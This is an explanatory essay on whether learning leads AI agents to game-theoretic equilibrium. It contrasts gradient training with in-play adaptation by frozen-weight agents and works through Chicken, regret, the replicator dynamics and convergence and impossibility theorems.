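# Training-time learning versus in-play learning as routes to equilibrium for AI agents

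## What does it mean for learning to lead to equilibrium, and when does an AI agent learn?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Economists often defend the concept by arguing that, whatever strategies players start with, they learn from experience to play an equilibrium or something close to one.

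AI agents complicate this defence because they can learn at two different times. Most run on a neural network, which uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Developers set the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges them in the direction that improves a score. This learning usually stops before anyone uses the agent. But an agent with frozen weights may still act differently in the tenth round of a game than in the first, because its input now includes a record of the previous nine rounds. That also looks like learning. A theorem about learning players may hold for only one of these processes.

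### One small game

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In the game of Chicken two drivers race towards each other, and each can dare or yield. Panageas, Yan and Patris, in *Other Notions of Equilibria*, use these payoffs, with the row driver's first:

| | Column dares | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
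| **Row yields** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

A strategy is a player's rule for choosing. It may be pure (always dare) or mixed (dare with some probability). In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3. Let p be the chance that the other driver yields. Daring earns 7p on average and yielding earns 6p + 2(1 − p), and these are equal exactly when p = 2/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 14/3, or about 4.67.

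Both drivers could do better with a referee who acts like a traffic light. Suppose the referee picks one of three outcomes with equal chance (both yield, only Row dares, only Column dares) and tells each driver privately what to do. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so obeying has an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring has one of (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other was told to yield, so daring gives 7 and yielding gives 6. Neither has a reason to disobey if the other obeys, so this joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium, and each driver averages 5. No pair of independent strategies could produce it, because if each driver sometimes dares independently, both will sometimes dare at once.

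A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to satisfy than a correlated equilibrium. *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) explains the difference by when players decide whether to follow the advice. In a correlated equilibrium, players have no reason to disobey even after they hear the advice. In a coarse one, they must choose beforehand between following whatever advice they get and playing one fixed action, and following is at least as good. The two notions coincide in Chicken, since a driver who commits to daring departs from the advice only when the advice is to yield. With three or more actions they can differ, and the coarse notion can be very weak. Barakat notes that some coarse correlated equilibria use only strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

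Theorists care about so weak a notion because fairly simple learners reach it. The link is regret: the payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight minus the payoff received. If a(t) is the player's own action in round t and b(t) the action of the others, then over T rounds

regret = max over a of Σ u(a, b(t)) − Σ u(a(t), b(t)).

Suppose Column yields in five rounds of six and dares in one, while Row yields throughout. Row collects 5 × 6 + 2 = 32. Constant daring against the same moves would have collected 5 × 7 + 0 = 35, so Row's regret is 3, or half a point per round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero or below as play goes on, whatever the others do. If every player is such a learner, the record of joint play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, a result that Barakat traces to James Hannan in 1957. To see why, suppose the referee picks a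 past round at random and advises each player to repeat what they did in it. The most a player could gain by ignoring this advice in favour of a fixed action equals that player's regret per round, so the possible gain also shrinks to zero or below.

Here the whole history of play converges to a set, but the players' strategies at any given moment may keep changing forever. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) find other kinds of theorem: some prove that play converges to an equilibrium, others that players come to predict their opponents correctly, and others that payoffs exceed some threshold.

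Players' action frequencies can converge to a Nash equilibrium while their payoffs stay far below what that equilibrium would give them. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, retell an example in which two players each earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Both use fictitious play, which means that each counts the other's past actions and plays a best response to the observed frequencies. Suppose both begin with a mild expectation that the other will choose B. Both therefore choose A. The counts then favour A, so both switch to B, and they continue to alternate in step forever. Each player's frequencies approach half and half, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but neither player ever earns anything. If they chose their actions by tossing coins, each would average 1/2 per round. Fudenberg and Levine do not consider this a satisfactory way of converging to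 equilibrium, and it is hard to see why anyone would, at least if the players are supposed to be real.

### Why reasoning is not enough

Fudenberg and Levine's *The Theory of Learning in Games* describes the traditional explanation of equilibrium, in which players find the equilibrium by analysis and introspection, without learning. This explanation assumes that the rules, the payoffs and the players' rationality are all common knowledge.

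Chicken shows the problem with this. Suppose both drivers dare because each expects the other to yield. Neither has reasoned badly, since daring is the best response if you expect your opponent to yield, and yielding is the best response if you expect your opponent to dare. Each driver can therefore justify expecting the other to yield by believing that the other expects him to dare, and can support that belief with further beliefs of the same kind, through any number of levels. Game theorists call a strategy rationalizable when such a chain of beliefs supports it, and both actions in Chicken qualify. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* sets out this notion in full. So the drivers can be rational, know that they are both rational, know that they know it, and still crash. They crash because their expectations don't agree, and Fudenberg and Levine stress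 that common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee such agreement.

*A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) summarises the conditions Aumann and Brandenburger gave in 1995 for players' beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the other's beliefs and knows that the other is rational. With more players, the beliefs must be common knowledge and must come from a common prior, a single probability distribution from which all the players start. But Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, points out that nobody knows how players arrive at a common prior before they play. Ismail drops the common prior and assumes only that players know their beliefs will prove correct once the game takes place. In general, this assumption is logically inconsistent with mutual knowledge of rationality,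 but the two are consistent in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Players can also come to agree on what to expect through experience. Drivers who have met fifty times can base their expectations on those encounters. *Whither Game Theory?* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2016) gives three reasons why most economists have come to favour this explanation. First, commuters settle into routes that none of them can improve on, and they plainly don't do it by working out the rational play of everyone else on the road. Second, laboratory subjects seldom start at an equilibrium, but in many games they move towards one as they repeat the game and see the results. Third, reasoning from first principles can't tell a driver which side of the road the others use. The learners in these examples try to do well for themselves, not to reach equilibrium, and the theorist asks whether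 equilibrium results.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the record

An AI agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to a probability for each action. We can write it as π(a | h; w), where a is an action, h is the history the agent has observed, and w is its weights. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes its agents this way. Experience can change the agent's action probabilities through w or h. Training-time learning changes w before deployment, through gradient or similar updates. In-play learning is a change in the agent's behaviour during deployed play, in response to what has happened in that play. If the weights are frozen, this change must come through h, meaning the agent's context and any memory it keeps.

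The vocabulary of learning in games then translates in two ways.

| | Training-time learning | In-play learning with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Player** | A changing set of weights | A fixed policy with a growing record |
| **Round** | An episode, or a gradient step computed from many episodes | A real move in the deployed game |
| **Observation** | Actions and rewards in training episodes, sometimes with extra information about the other agents | Whatever the deployed agent can see of past moves and payoffs |
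| **Update** | A change in the weights | An addition to the history; the weights stay as they are |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines an episode as a sequence of states, actions and rewards that runs from a starting point to an end. An episode can include many moves. Weis and colleagues, for example, trained agents on episodes of a hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The policy therefore played a hundred rounds in what counted as one round for training the weights.

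The number of players is not always obvious either. Developers sometimes train one shared set of weights on the experience of every agent in the game, so a two-player game has one learner. Maisonhaute and colleagues list this technique as parameter sharing. Once deployed, the copies accumulate separate histories and can begin to behave differently.

The information available to agents can also change when training ends. Many training methods give the learning algorithm information about all the agents, for instance through a "critic" that evaluates each agent's actions using what all the agents saw and did. After training, the agents act on local information alone. Maisonhaute and colleagues add that such methods need a separate training phase, so developers cannot use them where training and execution merge.

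Training-time and in-play learning differ most in their update rules. In training, each gradient step follows a rule that the developer chose and can write down. During play, a trained network responds to a growing history by a rule that training produced, so researchers have to discover that rule by experiment or assume it for a proof. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tests language models in repeated games and measures their regret. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes assumptions about how such models forecast their opponents and respond to the forecasts, and derives Nash-like play in the long run. Neither paper involves training on the game being played.

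Three recent papers explicitly separate training-time learning from in-play learning. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) contrasts reinforcement learning, which optimises an agent for a particular game through repeated training, with language agents that revise their decisions over a few repeated games. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) contrasts policies that developers train and then deploy unchanged with adaptation that needs no parameter updates. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the conditions under which a training procedure works from those its finished policy can handle after deployment.

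In one experiment by Weis and colleagues, both processes run at once. They trained an agent against a wide range of simple opponents, each defined by five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which opponent it faced, but it learned to work this out within an episode and switch to the best response. The researchers then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent kept adapting within every episode, while its opponent also changed from one episode to the next. The frozen agent was therefore still learning in its behaviour, though its weights no longer changed.

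A repeated game consists of many rounds of the same game, called the stage game, between the same players. A strategy for the repeated game assigns a choice, possibly a random one, to every possible history. Once w stops changing, π(a | h; w) is such a strategy. Shoham and colleagues remark that most strategies in repeated games embody a learning rule of some sort, and a frozen agent that adapts is an example. It learns with respect to the stage game while following one unchanging strategy in the repeated game.

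### Five reasons to study learning

Shoham and colleagues complained that researchers on multi-agent learning seldom made clear which problem they were solving, and they separated five agendas.

The computational agenda treats learning as an algorithm for finding properties of a game, such as its equilibria. George Brown proposed fictitious play for this purpose in 1951. According to Fudenberg and Levine, early theorists saw it as a thought process by which players might find an equilibrium without actually playing, which is why it was called "fictitious". On that view, it isn't a problem that the two players alternate in step and earn nothing, as long as their average behaviour correctly identifies the equilibrium.

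Training is usually a way to compute an equilibrium. The episodes are steps in the calculation, typically run in a simulator where moves have no real consequences for anyone. The developer can run as many as the budget allows, supply information that no real player would have, and discard every intermediate policy. The important questions are whether the procedure finds an equilibrium and how much computing it takes.

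Claims about deployed agents fall under the other four agendas. A prediction that the pricing agents of two rival shops will settle on high prices is a descriptive claim, and the evidence for it has to come from how those agents actually adapt. Whether each shop's way of adapting is a best response to the other's is a question for what Shoham and colleagues call the normative agenda, the study of which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. The remaining two agendas are prescriptive. In the cooperative one, a designer decides how the parts of a single system should learn to serve a common goal. Equilibrium rarely matters there because the parts are not free to deviate. In the non-cooperative one, the designer wants an agent that earns a high reward against its likely opponents, and convergence to equilibrium is not a goal in itself.

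Training can serve the prescriptive agendas too. A developer may train a team of robots to cooperate, or a poker program to win. Success then depends on what the finished policy does among the partners or opponents it meets. A proof that training finds an equilibrium only describes the output of a calculation. We need further premises about which policy the developer keeps and whom it will face before we can conclude how the agent will behave.

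Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that the list leans too heavily on game theory. A player in simulated robot soccer has ten teammates and eleven opponents and must make decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. One can in principle describe the match as a game, but Stone saw little hope of identifying any equilibrium with the methods of the time. Part of the objection would stand even with better methods, because a situation can have an equilibrium that is not much use to the agents acting in it.

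Fudenberg and Levine (2007) replied from economics in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*. They wrote that economists put description and prediction first, asking when play should resemble an equilibrium, which equilibrium it should resemble, and what happens if learning fails to converge. They left computation largely to computer scientists and had little interest in the normative agenda, since assuming that learning rules start out in equilibrium begs the question. The non-cooperative prescriptive agenda interested them because it may yield advice for players and may also improve prediction. The rules people use in games have evolved over a long period, so good rules may well be the ones in use. They agreed with Shoham and colleagues that there is no point in proving convergence for arbitrary rules; one needs some reason to think that a rule approximates how somebody behaves.

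This last requirement affects the two kinds of learning in AI agents differently. A theorem about gradient descent can describe a training run, because developers use gradient descent or something close to it. It describes in-play learning only if the network's response to its history resembles gradient descent, which researchers would have to show. The evolutionary argument does not transfer easily either, because a language model's habits of adaptation, though they may be excellent, have no long record of use in games.

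### Fixed pairs and large populations

Fudenberg and Levine also wanted more attention paid to the setting in which learning takes place. If the same two players meet every period, each may try to influence what the other does later, which Shoham and colleagues call teaching, and the natural benchmark is an equilibrium of the repeated game. If a large population is instead randomly re-paired each period, and each player sees only the play in their own match, a player's action today may still affect how today's opponent plays tomorrow. But the player is unlikely to meet that opponent, or anyone who has met that opponent, for a long time. If the population is large enough relative to the players' patience, playing myopically, considering only the current round, is approximately optimal. Much the same holds if everyone sees statistics for the whole population, since one player hardly affects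 them.

In Chicken, mutual yielding gives each driver a payoff of 6, but it is not an equilibrium of the stage game, because a driver who expects the other to yield can dare and get 7. Among strangers, mutual yielding will not last, but a population in which two-thirds always yield and one-third always dare can. Every driver then faces the odds of the mixed equilibrium, although no individual randomises, and the average payoff is 4.67.

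A fixed pair of drivers can do better by both yielding in every round, on the understanding that if one ever dares, the other will dare in every later round and the offender will yield. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a driver gives to a payoff one round later. Each driver gets 6 a round by keeping to the arrangement. A driver who breaks it gets 7 once and 2 a round from then on, which is equivalent to 7(1 − δ) + 2δ a round. If δ is at least 1/5, neither driver gains by breaking it, so mutual yielding is an equilibrium of the repeated game. This is an instance of the folk theorem. As Fudenberg and Levine state it in their 2016 article, sufficiently patient players can, under some technical conditions, sustain any feasible payoffs that are individually rational for each of them.

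The prediction that learning leads to equilibrium is therefore much vaguer for a fixed pair than for strangers, because a fixed pair could reach so many different equilibria. Experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma support this. In an analysis cited by Fudenberg and Levine, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that some 10 to 20 percent of subjects always defect, even where payoffs and patience favour cooperation.

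The population view also changes how to test for equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues observed that the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments, such as one in Toronto in 2005 with 495 entrants, never play the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random. Fudenberg and Levine replied that the test should instead be whether the population as a whole resembles an equilibrium. Individual players can be entirely predictable even when nobody can exploit the population on average. They don't need to be sophisticated either. In the model in *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory* (Block, Fudenberg and Levine, 2019), agents remember only the last period and see only the overall distribution of payoffs, yet aggregate play comes close to Nash equilibrium in generic games.

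For in-play learning, the setting an AI agent is in depends on how it is deployed. A purchasing agent that deals with the same supplier's agent every week is half of a fixed pair. An agent that bargains with a stream of anonymous strangers is closer to random matching, provided that it keeps some record between encounters. If its memory is wiped each time, it cannot learn about the population. Copies of the same model add a further difficulty. The case for myopic play assumes that each player is a negligible part of the population, which is false of a company whose single model conducts a tenth of all the negotiations in a market.

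In training, the length of the episode and the choice of partners determine which game the agent learns to play. If an episode is a single round, the agent has no history to respond to and can learn only the stage game. If an episode is a hundred rounds against the same partner, the return to an early defection includes the effects of the partner's later response, so training searches among strategies for the repeated game. Weis and colleagues chose a hundred rounds to approximate an endless game in which cooperative equilibria exist. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a simple opponent drawn at random, with no label to identify the opponent. Partners were therefore matched roughly at random between episodes and stayed fixed within each one.

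Two co-trained agents, whose weights change while they play against each other, are also a fixed pair in the sense that each agent's update changes the opponent the other will meet in the next episode. Standard independent learning ignores this effect. Each agent treats the other as part of the environment and improves its own return. Fudenberg and Levine justify the same myopia by assuming a large population, but here the population is two. This doesn't matter if training is only a way of computing an equilibrium, since it is then enough that the computation works. But if training is supposed to show how self-interested players would learn to deal with each other, the myopia needs a justification other than population size.

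## Does gradient training approach an equilibrium while it runs?

Suppose a developer trains two agents against each other, updating each agent's weights along the gradient of its own reward. Apart from sampling noise, the current pair of policies then determines the next pair. Whether this sequence of policies approaches a Nash equilibrium depends on the game. Mathematicians have proved that it does in some classes of game, but in others it circles the equilibrium or spirals away from it.

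Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the other agent as part of the environment is correct only while that agent's policy stays fixed. The theory of single-agent training is therefore not enough to determine whether gradient training approaches an equilibrium while the other agent is also learning.

### From the policy gradient to the replicator equation

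The simplest case is a game with one round and no states, where a policy is just a list of probabilities. Agents usually produce such a list with a softmax: the network gives each action a number y(a), called a logit, and plays it with probability

π(a) = exp(y(a)) / Σ exp(y(b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Let u(a) be the expected payoff of action a against the other players' current policies, and let ū = Σ π(a)u(a) be the agent's own expected payoff. The difference u(a) − ū is the advantage of action a. Treat the logits themselves as the weights. Raising y(a) raises π(a) and takes the extra probability from the other actions in proportion to their size, so differentiating ū gives

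∂ū/∂y(a) = π(a)[u(a) − ū].

Ordinary gradient ascent moves each logit at this rate. The rate includes the factor π(a) because an action the agent rarely plays has little effect on its average payoff.

The natural gradient removes that factor. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how much the logits change, and it does so by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix F = diag(π) − ππᵀ, the Fisher information matrix. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives the calculation in a short remark. The ordinary gradient equals F times the list of payoffs u, so multiplying by the inverse leaves u itself, up to a constant that the softmax ignores. Each logit therefore rises at a rate equal to its action's payoff, and the probabilities follow

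dπ(a)/dt = π(a)[u(a) − ū].

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. Biologists use it to model populations in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Here the probability of an action takes the place of a strategy's share of the population.

The same substitution for the ordinary gradient gives a messier equation. With A(a) for the advantage,

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)[π(a)A(a) − Σ π(b)²A(b)].

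In Chicken, the natural and ordinary gradients push Row in the same direction but at different speeds. Let r be Row's probability of yielding and c Column's. Yielding earns Row 2 − 3c more than daring does, so the natural gradient gives dr/dt = r(1 − r)(2 − 3c), while the ordinary gradient gives dr/dt = 2r²(1 − r)²(2 − 3c). The ordinary gradient therefore moves Row at 2r(1 − r) times the speed of the natural gradient, which is half the speed when Row is equally likely to yield or dare, and about a fiftieth when Row yields 99 percent of the time. Under the ordinary gradient, an agent that has nearly settled on an action is very slow to abandon it, even if a change in the opponent has made it a bad one.

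With three or more actions, the paths can differ as well as the speeds. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compared the replicator equation with the ordinary gradient in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors. Under the replicator equation, play circles the equilibrium and its average over time converges there. Under the ordinary gradient, the average does not converge to the equilibrium. They also trained an agent on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The opponent showed heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. When they added a third action that always lost, the regret of the ordinary gradient grew in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas a discrete form of the replicator equation kept its regret constant. They then changed one line of the training code to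 skip the gradient through the softmax, which beat the standard method on small poker games. Theorems about the replicator equation thus carry over to natural-gradient training in this simple setting, but they need to be checked again for the ordinary gradient.

Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, explain how rest points of the replicator equation relate to Nash equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, meaning that play which starts there stays there, but some rest points are not equilibria. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a rest point of this kind, because the equation cannot raise the probability of defection once it is zero. But a rest point that attracts all play starting close enough to it must be a Nash equilibrium.

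Training can move away from an equilibrium even when it starts nearby. In Chicken's mixed equilibrium, r and c are both 2/3. Suppose Row starts slightly above this and Column slightly below. Then 2 − 3c is positive, so Row yields more often, and 2 − 3r is negative, so Column yields less often. The gap widens until Row always yields and Column always dares. Two separately trained drivers therefore end up at one of the pure equilibria, and a tiny difference in their starting weights determines which driver gets the payoff of 7.

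### Two convergence theorems

In matching pennies, gradient training moves the two players in circles, because each time one adjusts, the other has a new reason to change. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training can escape such cycles in every two-player zero-sum stochastic game if one player learns much more slowly than the other. In a stochastic game, play moves between states, and the players' actions determine both the reward and the chances of reaching each next state. Each player in their model sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, but never the other's actions. After each episode, it adjusts its policy slightly along a gradient estimated from that episode alone.

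The unequal speeds matter because the fast learner stays close to a best response to the slow learner's current policy. The slow learner is in effect training against its worst possible opponent, and by improving its result against that opponent, it approaches a policy with the best guaranteed result against any opponent. In a zero-sum game, such a policy is an equilibrium policy. Anne Condon found a similar pattern in 1990 for a simpler class of games. Play can cycle if both players repeatedly switch to best responses, but it converges if one computes best responses while the other improves its policy by a standard iterative method.

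To get within ε of the equilibrium value, the slow player's learning rate must be of order ε^10.5 and the fast player's of order ε^6. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the fast player's rate is about 30,000 times the slow player's. The number of episodes needed grows polynomially with 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, and a coefficient for how hard some states are to reach. Both players must also keep taking some actions at random. The error bound is on the average error of the slow player's policies over the run, so it describes a typical policy and may not hold for the last one. The players have to agree beforehand which of them will be slow, and Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether this coordination is necessary.

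With more players, or with interests that only partly conflict, the known guarantee is local. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) examines which equilibria of a general stochastic game attract nearby policies. One sufficient condition, similar to the second-derivative test for a maximum, is that after any small joint displacement from the equilibrium, the players' own gradients, taken together, point back towards it. If training starts close enough to such an equilibrium, it converges there with high probability, and after n episodes the squared distance is of order 1/√n. If an equilibrium is strict, meaning that every player would lose by any deviation, a small change to the update lets training reach it in a finite number of steps despite the noise in the gradients.

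Chicken's two pure equilibria are strict, so they attract nearby runs. Its mixed equilibrium does not, as the widening gap between the drivers showed. The equilibrium of matching pennies does not attract runs either, because a run displaced from it is neither pulled back nor pushed away. The theorem also does not guarantee that a run starting from random weights will ever come near an equilibrium that attracts.

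Both proofs depend on a property called gradient dominance, which means that a player's gain from switching to any other policy is at most a constant times the gain estimated from its gradient for a move in the best direction. If that estimate is zero for every player, no one has a profitable deviation, and the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Without this property, training could get stuck on a minor peak, because a player's expected return in a stochastic game is not a concave function of its policy.

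### What neural networks and shared weights change

Gradient dominance holds when the policy is a table with a separate entry for every action in every state. Such tables soon become too large to store. An agent that remembers every round of a hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemma could face any of 4⁹⁹ (about 4 × 10⁵⁹) histories before the last round. A neural network avoids the table by using the same weights for all histories, so changing its response to one usually changes its response to others.

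By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is the gradient with respect to the table, multiplied by a matrix of each probability's sensitivity to each weight. This product can be zero even when the table's gradient isn't. The agent could then do better by changing its policy, but not through any small change in its weights. It may be at a local optimum that a larger change would escape, or its network may be unable to represent the better policy. If the network can't distinguish two kinds of opponent, for example, training may settle on a compromise that is a best response to neither. Flat training curves are therefore not enough to establish that the agents are in equilibrium.

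Self-play with shared weights breaks another of the theorems' assumptions, that each player is a separate learner with its own policy and gradient. Daskalakis and colleagues class self-play as a centralised method. A developer can't apply their remedy of unequal learning rates when one set of weights plays both sides.

Sharing weights can also change which equilibrium training finds. In Chicken, it forces r = c. If each copy's experience pushes the shared weights towards a higher payoff for that copy, the probability of yielding rises whenever it is below 2/3 and falls whenever it is above. Training then converges to the mixed equilibrium, whereas two separate learners would drift away from it. According to *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), Bernasconi and colleagues showed that in symmetric games, softmax policy gradient is locally attracted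 to evolutionarily stable strategies, which rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone uses them. The mixed equilibrium in Chicken is one such strategy. If the developer instead rewards the network for the total payoff of both copies, it learns to always yield, which gives both copies a higher payoff than the mixed equilibrium but is not an equilibrium of the stage game.

### Why separate owners cannot always reach Nash

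Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no update rule in a broad class converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with exactly one equilibrium. The rules in this class are uncoupled, meaning that no player's adjustments depend on the other players' payoffs. A player may still observe everything the others do and use its own payoffs in any way. The rules are also smooth and deterministic, depend only on the current strategies, and return to the equilibrium at an exponential rate after any small displacement.

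One of their proofs uses a game with three players in a ring, each with two actions. A player earns 1 for choosing a different action from the next player's and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 1/2.

If Player 3's payoff for one of the two kinds of mismatch rises from 1 to 1.1, Player 1's equilibrium probability moves from 0.5 to about 0.524, because Player 3 mixes only if both of its actions earn the same, and that depends on what Player 1 does. The other two players' probabilities stay at 0.5. A rule that finds the new equilibrium must leave Player 1's probability unchanged there. But an uncoupled rule adjusts Player 1 using only Player 1's own payoffs, which are the same in both games, so it must also leave Player 1 at 0.524 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 0.5. The same holds for every small displacement of Player 1, and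 for Players 2 and 3. No player corrects its own error, because the error would be the right choice in another game that the player can't distinguish from this one.

Near an equilibrium, a table of derivatives called the Jacobian describes how each player's rate of adjustment depends on each player's displacement. Its diagonal entries, which describe how players respond to their own displacements, are all zero, as shown above. The eigenvalues, which give the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink, must therefore add up to zero, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal. Displacements die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the sum is zero. For the natural gradient, the eigenvalues are −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i, so most displacements spiral outwards. The ordinary gradient halves all three eigenvalues, so play still spirals outwards,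 but more slowly.

Real training runs don't strictly belong to this class, because their gradients come from random samples and many optimisers use momentum, which depends on past gradients as well as the current policy. Extra internal state of this kind can help convergence. According to a summary in Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, every isolated equilibrium in which players mix over all their actions has some higher-order gradient method that converges to it from nearby, but no single method of this sort works in every game.

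Whether training approaches an equilibrium can depend on who runs it. Suppose a supplier and a retailer each train a bargaining agent against the other's, and neither reveals its costs. Each can respond to the other agent's actions but not to its reward function, so their joint training is uncoupled. A single developer who trains both agents knows both reward functions and can use them in the updates. Hart and Mas-Colell give the simplest such rule, which is to compute the equilibrium and move every player's strategy straight towards it.

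The developer has to use its knowledge of every agent's rewards, though. If it runs an independent policy gradient for each agent, as many do, the training is still uncoupled even though one company owns all the code. This is true even if each agent's critic sees every agent's observations and actions but estimates only its own agent's reward, because uncoupled training can use information about what the other agents see and do. Separate owners can avoid the theorem's limit by disclosing their rewards, or if they know that the game has a special structure. In a two-player zero-sum game, for instance, each player can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own, so the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues doesn't contradict this one.

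### Reaching Nash by random search

Players who act at random and remember a little can reach equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, give a rule that works in every game with a pure equilibrium. A player repeats its last action if all players have just repeated theirs and its own was a best reply to the others'. Otherwise it chooses at random. Any player who could do better therefore chooses at random, so play can settle only at an equilibrium, and eventually the random choices produce one twice in a row. Two rounds of memory are enough for this, but one is not enough in general. For mixed equilibria, similar rules with longer but finite memories get as close as desired.

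A procedure that eventually reaches equilibrium can take a long time to do so. With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the wait averages about a million rounds. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, proved that no uncoupled procedure avoids exponential growth in the number of players. They split the players into two halves, each with a secret set of joint actions that give its members high payoffs. If the chosen joint action is outside a half's set, two members of that half play matching pennies, so one of them always wants to change actions. A pure equilibrium exists only if the two secret sets overlap. To find out, the halves may have to exchange as many bits as there are joint actions, which is 2ⁿ for n players. With thirty players who reveal one bit each per round, that takes at least 35 million rounds.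 The number of bits is also exponential for mixed equilibria but only polynomial for correlated equilibria, so the size of the game does not explain why Nash equilibrium is slow to reach.

An agent that trains on hundred-round episodes is choosing among whole strategies for the repeated game. There are far too many of these to find an equilibrium by trying combinations at random, even though a simulator can run a million rounds of a small game with little compute. Gradient training also makes actions that have done badly less likely, so it doesn't search at random. Hart and Mas-Colell consider exhaustive experimentation key to their positive results, and they note that even a mild rule against ever playing the currently worst action would prevent convergence in the ring game.

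The games in these proofs are worst cases, and typical games may be easier. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) studied games that have at least one pure equilibrium and in which players are never indifferent between their own actions. They proved that if there are many players relative to the number of actions, then in all but an exponentially small fraction of these games, a sequence of best responses leads from any starting point to a pure equilibrium. In those games, players will therefore eventually reach a pure equilibrium by following an uncoupled rule in which each player sometimes best-responds and sometimes stays put. The impossibility theorem thus seems less discouraging for large groups of agents, but this result has little bearing on a pair of agents with many strategies each. Johnston and colleagues also do not address how long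 convergence takes.

### Can any rule reach Nash in every game?

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement of uncoupledness. Its theorem covers every continuous rule that maps all players' current strategies to their next ones without randomness or memory, including rules that a trainer with full knowledge of the rewards might use. The paper gives a game in which no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria.

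Under Milionis and colleagues' strict definition, a rule converges only if its set of chain recurrent points is exactly the set of Nash equilibria. A combination of strategies is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges, which they compare to rounding errors manipulated by an adversary. A theorem by Charles Conley shows that play under any such rule eventually approaches the set of chain recurrent points. If that set differs from the set of Nash equilibria, play from some starting points will cycle, settle somewhere that isn't an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium.

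The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop of six segments. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all strategies doesn't, a continuous rule can't move the whole space onto the loop in the required way. This is much the same reason that one can't press a disc of dough onto its own rim without tearing it.

Such a loop of equilibria requires exact numerical coincidences in the payoffs. Games with these coincidences are called degenerate, and almost all games are non-degenerate. Milionis and colleagues show that every non-degenerate game has a rule that converges in their sense. They also prove that the failure persists for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by deviating, in a set of games of positive measure. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their method works for ε up to about 0.09. The two results are compatible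 because convergence now requires the chain recurrent set to match the whole set of approximate equilibria, and a rule that leads to one exact equilibrium doesn't satisfy that.

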